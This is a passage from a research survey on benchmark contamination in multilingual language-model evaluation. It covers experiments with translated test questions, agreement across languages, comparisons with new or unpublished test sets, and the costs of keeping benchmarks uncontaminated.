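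*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem. It uses 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options and a made-up private fact that determines which one is correct. Singh trained one adapter on half of the facts and a second on the other half, then tested both on every task. This keeps the amount of training and the difficulty of the task the same when comparing the two adapters. Training on the relevant fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and type of task. The tasks were not translated, but the same design would work with Arabic questions.

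Abbas and colleagues also tested XQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduced. After training on all the Arabic items, Llama rose from 36 to 57, Gemma from 36 to 61 and Qwen from 46 to 56, although Qwen had dipped after training on 10% of them. Mistral rose from 30 to 46 with 10% of the items, then fell to 11 with all of them. The passage already contains the answer, so memorizing it helps a model less. The three increases may reflect practice at extracting short answers, and Mistral's drop looks like damage from training.

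Detectors that used the English questions again found little evidence of contamination. Min-K%++ had an AUROC of 33% to 44% on MMLU and 43% to 56% on XQuAD. Guessing gives 50% on both. The MMLU figures are all below chance, which suggests that the two groups of questions differed in some way unrelated to training. The team didn't run a clean model, which could have confirmed this.

In a version of TS-Guessing, the team shuffled the options, hid a wrong one, and checked whether the model responded with the correct answer's old position. Llama did so 64% of the time after training on half of the Arabic questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The other models were mostly near or below chance, and none could supply much of the hidden text.

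### Agreement between languages

Because English-only tests had missed the contamination, Abbas and colleagues proposed comparing a model's answers across languages. Their measure is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French, whether or not that answer is correct. They compare it with a baseline of (1/4)² = 1/16, or about 6%, the probability that random guesses among four options would agree in all three languages.

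This baseline is too low for any model that knows some of the answers. Suppose a model is right with probability *a* in each language, its errors are independent, and it chooses among the three wrong options equally often. It gives the same answer in all three languages with probability

*a*³ + (1 − *a*)³/9.

The first term is the probability of three correct answers, and the second is the probability of three identical wrong ones. Their sum is 1/16 at *a* = 0.25 and 22% at *a* = 0.6, so a clean model with 60% accuracy would look highly suspicious against the baseline.

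The table applies the formula to the four models, assuming that each is as accurate in Arabic and French as in English. The paper doesn't report their accuracy in Arabic or French.

| Model | Arabic questions | English accuracy | Agreement expected from accuracy | Agreement measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 57.7% | 20% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | all | 69.0% | 33% | 30.5% |
| Qwen | none | 55.3% | 18% | 9.0% |
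| Qwen | all | 58.1% | 20% | 49.0% |
| Llama | none | 33.2% | 7% | 17.6% |
| Llama | all | 43.1% | 10% | 34.5% |
| Gemma | none | 22.0% | 6% | 27.4% |
| Gemma | all | 28.4% | 6% | 85.1% |

Mistral gained the most in English, and its answers agree with each other about as much as its accuracy alone would produce. After training on the Arabic questions, the other three models' answers agree with each other far more than the formula predicts. The size of Qwen's increase is uncertain because its clean figure of 9.0% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 11.7 points.

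Gemma has the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy. It gave the same answer in all three languages 85.1% of the time but was right in English only 28.4% of the time, so it gave the same wrong answer to more than half of the questions. A strong preference for one letter can produce that pattern, but memorising the correct answers can't. A model that always answered B would give the same answer in every language and be right about a quarter of the time. To rule out a letter preference, a tester could shuffle the options separately in each language and compare the chosen options instead of the letters.

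Models can often choose the same answer in different languages even without deliberate contamination. For *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated several English tests into 61 languages. The 23 open models they tested had an average accuracy between 26% and 36% on the translated MMLU questions. If their errors were independent across languages, models this accurate would choose the same option in two languages about 25% to 27% of the time. They did so 47% to 59% of the time, averaged over all pairs of languages. A preference for certain letters can't explain this, because the models ranked the options by the probability of their text instead of answering with letters. They may have favoured the same kinds of answer in every language. Some could have trained on MMLU, but their low accuracy makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation.

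*MultiLoKo* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge in 31 languages, uses a stricter measure. It takes the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of two languages and reports the share answered correctly in both. This share was below 50% even for the best models. Models that answer a question correctly in one language thus often fail to do so in another, while wrong answers can be very consistent across languages.

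Low agreement between a model's answers in different languages has also been read as a sign of contamination. *Beyond English*, a master's thesis (Adapa, 2026), tested LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Many of its answers were correct in English but wrong in French, which the thesis attributes largely to memorised English patterns. However, the same gap would appear if the model were simply worse at French. Agreement between languages is therefore hard to use as evidence of contamination unless the tester has an uncontaminated version of the same model for comparison.

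### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Both experiments with translated questions exposed models to far more test material than an ordinary crawl would. In the final stage of training, Yao and colleagues used only the translated test. By contrast, Bordt and colleagues calculate that one copy of 10,000 benchmark questions would make up about 0.003% of the pretraining text of a model with 774 million parameters.

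The effect of contamination also depends on when it occurs during training. Bordt and colleagues inserted four copies of four English benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. The models trained on translations were tested without any further training, which might have reduced their gains.

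In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) spread English test questions throughout the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the Spanish MMLU questions had about half the effect of the English ones on LLaMA3. If that ratio also held for light exposure, four Spanish copies of a question would raise accuracy by about half a point. Nobody has tested this, and larger models would probably retain more.

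Models can be exposed more heavily if test questions enter the data used late in training. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately added complete test sets at that stage when training a set of English–French models and found a substantial effect on scores. The paper considers such intensive leakage unlikely in ordinary pretraining data.

Machine-translated corpora could also multiply the copies of test questions. Idahl and colleagues found matches for MMLU and HellaSwag in their English source pages, and any question such a search misses could be translated into every target language.

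The experiments show that training on translated test questions can raise a model's English score and escape detection in English. They can't show how large the effect is for a model accidentally trained on a few of them.

### From English to other languages

When a benchmark is translated from English, a model is more likely to have been trained on the English questions and tested in another language than the reverse. Yao and colleagues included one comparison of this kind. The LLaMA3 model trained on the English MMLU questions scored 98% on them but averaged only 52% across the test's language versions, the second-lowest average for any training language. Training on the French questions gave the highest average.

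Experiments that teach models new facts also suggest that knowledge learned in English often transfers poorly to other languages. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 100 invented questions and answers about a future world, so that the answers could not already be in any model's training data. One question is how people track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". After 12 training passes through the English version, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of reworded questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. Errors in the machine-translated Zulu questions may account for some of the gap. Knowledge transferred more easily between related languages, such as Spanish and Italian.

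In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied how facts transfer between languages in pretraining. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of Persian. For the strictest test, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 facts. If the model still got one of these facts right in Persian, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, it must have learned the fact from English text.

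Most facts the model had learned in English did not transfer. Those about Persian people and places, which are rare in English text, hardly transferred. Transfer looked much stronger when the wrong options were drawn at random, because the model could often pick an Iranian city for a Persian name without knowing the fact. Larger models may transfer more. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Srivastava and colleagues in which language models recalled memorised English texts when prompted in other languages, including lower-resource ones.

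Arabic and the seven languages in Yao and colleagues' experiment all have plenty of text online. In a low-resource language, contamination could be a larger or smaller risk. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian speech recognition, argues that contamination is more likely in such languages because their few available texts are reused so widely. But Kocyigit and colleagues found that a model also needs some command of the language to benefit, since training on Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese test items made no difference. A Swahili benchmark may therefore be at greater risk from copies of its own questions than from the English originals.

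## Comparisons with new and unpublished test sets

Another way to look for contamination in a released model is to compare its score on a public test with its score on a matched test that it can't have trained on, because the matched test was written later or kept private. If the model does worse on the matched test, contamination may have raised its score on the public one. This method works for closed models. It can also reveal cross-lingual contamination, as long as the items are new in every language, which excludes a new Swahili translation of an old English question.

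### Four explanations for a five-point drop

Suppose a model gets 70% on 500 Swahili quiz questions that went online years ago and 65% on 500 questions written last month.

The model may have memorised some of the old answers. Memorising a seventh of the old answers would be enough to raise its score from 65% to 70%.

The new questions may also be harder, perhaps because their wrong options are more plausible. Changes of this kind can lower scores by far more than five points. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on exam questions and altered versions of those questions. Some altered versions required the model to answer without options or recognise that no option was correct. The best model scored 31 points lower on the altered questions in Polish and 28.4 points lower in English, although the study found little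 evidence of contamination.

A third possibility is a change of topic. A model that knows a lot about farm animals may know less about Tanzanian football.

Finally, the drop may be luck. The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is 2.0 points for the old quiz and 2.1 for the new one. For the difference it is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the drop therefore runs from about −1 to 11 points, so there may be no real drop at all. With 250 questions in each quiz, it would run from −3 to 13. Each quiz would need about 670 questions before a five-point drop ruled out zero.

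A model trained before the first quiz went online can serve as a control, which helps to separate the effect of contamination from those of difficulty and topic. Suppose this older model scores 60% on the first quiz and 56% on the new one, while a newer model's score falls by five points. The new quiz is then probably about four points harder, and the remaining point of the newer model's drop could be due to contamination. A better method is to write 1,000 questions together and publish a random half, so that the two halves differ in difficulty and topic only by chance.

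### Speech recognition in West Frisian

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* tested whether language models can correct the mistakes of a speech recogniser for West Frisian, a language spoken by about 400,000 people in the north of the Netherlands. The recogniser produces five candidate transcriptions of each recording, and the language model uses them to write a corrected one.

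The public test comes from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, mostly from public sources, particularly Wikipedia. A language model trained on those pages might restore a sentence from memory instead of working out what the speaker said. This risk is greater because the few public Frisian texts are heavily reused.

The researchers therefore built a second test from unpublished text. They took 103 sentences from a storybook, after checking that its text was not online, and a native speaker wrote another 100. Four men read the sentences aloud, which gave 811 recordings. The table shows word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct text.

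| | Common Voice | Unpublished text |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser alone | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| With a simple model of Frisian word sequences | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| Best of the five candidates | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Corrected by GPT-5.1 (best setting) | 8.9 | 13.8 |

GPT-5.1 removed a similar share of the recogniser's errors on both tests, 34% on the public one and 35% on the unpublished one. Its final error rate is much higher on the unpublished text, but the recogniser also did worse there, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on Common Voice. The higher final error rate is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.1 had seen the public test.

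The third row gives the result of always picking the candidate closest to the correct text. GPT-5.1 did better than this on both tests, so it must have supplied correct words that weren't in the best candidate. It could have memorized those words for Common Voice, but not for the unpublished text, where its lead was larger.

The study shows that GPT-5.1 can correct Frisian it hasn't trained on, but it doesn't rule out contamination in the Common Voice result. The errors in the new recordings may have been easier to correct, which could hide a benefit from memorizing Common Voice. The new test has only 203 different sentences and four speakers. A printed book can also enter training data through a scan, even if nobody finds it online.

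### Exams newer than the models

Exam boards write new questions every year, so researchers can compare a model's scores on past exams with its score on one held after its training cutoff. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, did this with the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which is set in English and Hindi. They gave 17 models 1,270 questions from 2019 to 2024 and 190 from the 2025 exam, which took place after every training cutoff they could find. Some of the results are below, as percentages of correct answers.

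| Model | 2019–2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.2 | 9.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 10.6 | 12.4 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.5 | 30.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.0 | 43.8 | −8.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.4 | 72.7 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7 | 77.4 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 84.8 | 79.5 | −5.3 |

Mukherjee and Ghosh conclude that any contamination is modest and affects closed models more than open ones. The second point is doubtful, because Llama 4 Maverick, which has downloadable weights, had the largest drop. The weakest models' small gains don't support it either, since random guessing also gained a point.

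GPT-5's drop could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, and the real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 190 questions as independent when they are probably about 95 questions in two languages. The 2025 exam may also have been harder, and the paper doesn't compare how human candidates did in each year.

Vietnam's school-leaving exam allows such a comparison because the ministry publishes the marks of more than a million candidates. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on papers from 2025 and 2026 in 11 subjects. Difficulty changed greatly between the two years. In Economics and Law, a candidate with 6 out of 10 did better than 8% of candidates in 2025 and 74% in 2026, and the number of perfect marks fell from 1,451 to two. Anyone comparing only a model's raw marks could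 easily have mistaken this change in difficulty for contamination. After adjusting for the candidates' results, the team found no significant difference in the models' performance between the years.

However, human marks are an imperfect control. Across 18 exams, the correlation between the candidates' average marks and a model's marks ranged from −0.14 to 0.35 and was never significant. Mathematics in 2025 was the hardest paper for people, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. Different models' marks were much more strongly correlated, with a correlation of 0.86 between Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5. A model would therefore be a better control than human candidates, if researchers could be sure it was uncontaminated.

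The strongest models' high scores also made any difference between the papers hard to detect. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each got full marks on eight of the 18 exams, and a model that gets every question right on both papers can't show a drop.

### A new translation test every year

WMT, the annual translation contest, commissions new test translations each year. When *Data Portraits* (2023) searched the Pile for reference translations from past contests, most of the documents with high overlap came from older tests. However, the Pile also contained a complete document from the 2020 test for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic.

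Models can be expected to score lower on the 2025 WMT test than on the 2024 one even without contamination, because the organisers made the 2025 test harder on purpose. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* how the organisers used a program to estimate the difficulty of news articles, social media posts and speech, and kept the hardest documents. Kocyigit and colleagues could compare the 2023 and 2024 tests because they had an uncontaminated copy of each model as a control.

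A new test set can contain old text. The English news articles date from February 2025, but the Japanese literary texts are two stories from 1938 and 1942 that had only recently appeared on the website the organisers used. A model may have trained on the stories from another source. However, the Chinese reference translations were new, and training on a source text without its translation seems to help a model very little.

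Using two measures of quality can help separate memorization from difficulty. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared machine translations of passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen, some with published English translations and some without. With three passages excluded, human ratings of the two groups were within 2.1 points of each other, but BLEU was 47% lower for the passages without a published translation. This could mean that the models remembered some of the published wording. However, their BLEU scores against the published versions were only 13 to 36, too low for word-for-word recall, and the style of the reference translations could explain part of the gap.

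### Hidden questions and stable rankings

*MultiLoKo* has a public half and a hidden half, each with 250 questions per language. Researchers can get a score on the hidden half only by submitting a model to an outside provider. The 11 models in the paper averaged 24% on the public half and 21% on the hidden one.

The questions in both the public and hidden halves were new when the team ran these models, so contamination with the questions can't explain why the models scored three points higher on the public half. The hidden half is harder by design, since its questions come from less-visited Wikipedia pages. The three-point gap is therefore a useful baseline for later models. If one scores eight points higher on the public half, about five of those points need another explanation. The comparison works best for the average over all languages, because chance alone can move the gap in a single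 language by about seven points in either direction.

Other studies look at whether a new test changes how models rank. *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024) compared models' scores on 1,003 unpublished Spanish exam questions, with English translations, to their scores on a similar set of MMLU questions. The correlation was 0.98, which the paper takes as a sign that contamination affects all the models to a similar degree.

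A high correlation can't show how large that effect is. If five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a public test and exactly ten points less on a private one, the correlation is 1. A high correlation can also hide one or two exceptions. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of FLORES with rewritten sentences, the rank correlation was at least 0.93 for every combination of language and place, even though two of the 32 models lost more than eight BLEU points. A stable ranking is reassuring for someone who only wants to choose the best model, but it doesn't show how good that model is.

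### What it costs to keep a test usable

A benchmark's authors can keep some or all of the items private. Someone then has to run every new model or handle submissions for as long as people use the test. To test a closed model, they also have to send the questions to its developer's servers. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps the best one can tune the model to the hidden items without reading them. Privacy also prevents the kind of inspection by which people found mistranslations in FLORES and MGSM, so errors in a private test may last longer.

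Encrypting the files takes much less work. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* recommends it to stop crawlers from collecting readable questions. Because that is the only aim, benchmark developers can put the password next to the download link. Encryption adds a small step for every user, and it stops working as soon as someone posts the decrypted file or copies a question into a blog.

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random code that test authors put in every test file. Model developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was probably trained on one of the files. Adding the code takes almost no effort, but it protects the test only if developers look for it. The code is also lost when a teacher copies a test question into an online quiz or a translator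 translates it into Swahili.

Replacing test sets regularly doesn't depend on anyone's cooperation, and contamination tests on released models have rarely flagged the newest benchmarks as contaminated, but this measure takes the most work. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three qualified Thai examiners wrote new questions and model answers before anyone took the test. This ruled out contamination with those items, but the exam had only three questions. For the speech part of the 2025 WMT test, the organisers collected about 2,700 videos per language and ended up with 59 to 86 clips. Replacing a test also makes scores from different years hard to compare, unless someone runs the same models on both tests.

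Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, present an economic model of this problem. They describe how well an item separates the best models as

φ(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* runs from 0 for an unexposed item to 1 for a fully exposed one. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. An item can therefore lose its value because models have trained on it or simply because they have improved, and privacy prevents only the first. The paper assumes that harder items are increasingly expensive to write. It argues that private producers will spend too little on them, because they receive only part of the benefit. Its proposed solution is a protected pool of items with public procedures, independent oversight and some public money.

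Rewriting old items takes less work than replacing them with entirely new ones. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to adapt FLORES sentences to new places. Each set of 200 took one person between four and 12 hours to review, and reviewers accepted an average of 70% of the drafts unchanged. The new sentences keep the structure of the old ones, so a model that has adapted to the style of FLORES may still have some advantage.

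### Too few writers and too few texts

Esposito and Zhang consider easy and medium items fairly simple to replace because many people can write them, but in a language with few professional writers, even easy items may be hard to commission.

New source texts can be scarce even in large languages. For the 2025 contest, the WMT organisers couldn't find enough suitable social media posts in Japanese or Czech. To compensate, they made the Japanese news part longer and used Czech conversations that users of a translation service had agreed to share. A language like West Frisian has far less new text to choose from each month.

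Translating from English avoids the need for new source texts. WMT's *Eleventh Conference on Machine Translation* (2026), the rules page for that year's contest, adds Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of Italy, and Northern Sámi, all with English as the source. This still requires qualified translators and someone to pay them. The sponsors include a Ladin cultural institute and a council for Ligurian heritage, but many languages have no such body. According to the page, many language pairs in the contest will have no human reference translation.

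The same few people usually have to check the result. Taguchi and colleagues inspected only 50 FLORES+ sentences per language because the work took their annotators so long. Machine drafts save less time when people have to correct most of them. For the rewritten FLORES sentences, the Filipino annotator changed seven of 200 drafts, while the Mongolian annotator changed 132. Part of this difference may be due to how strict each annotator was.

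If a language has only a few thousand clean, unpublished sentences, putting some in a private test leaves fewer for training the models that its speakers need. Asking people to write new sentences avoids this, but with few writers the test will reflect their habits. Nearly half of the sentences in the unpublished Frisian test came from one person.
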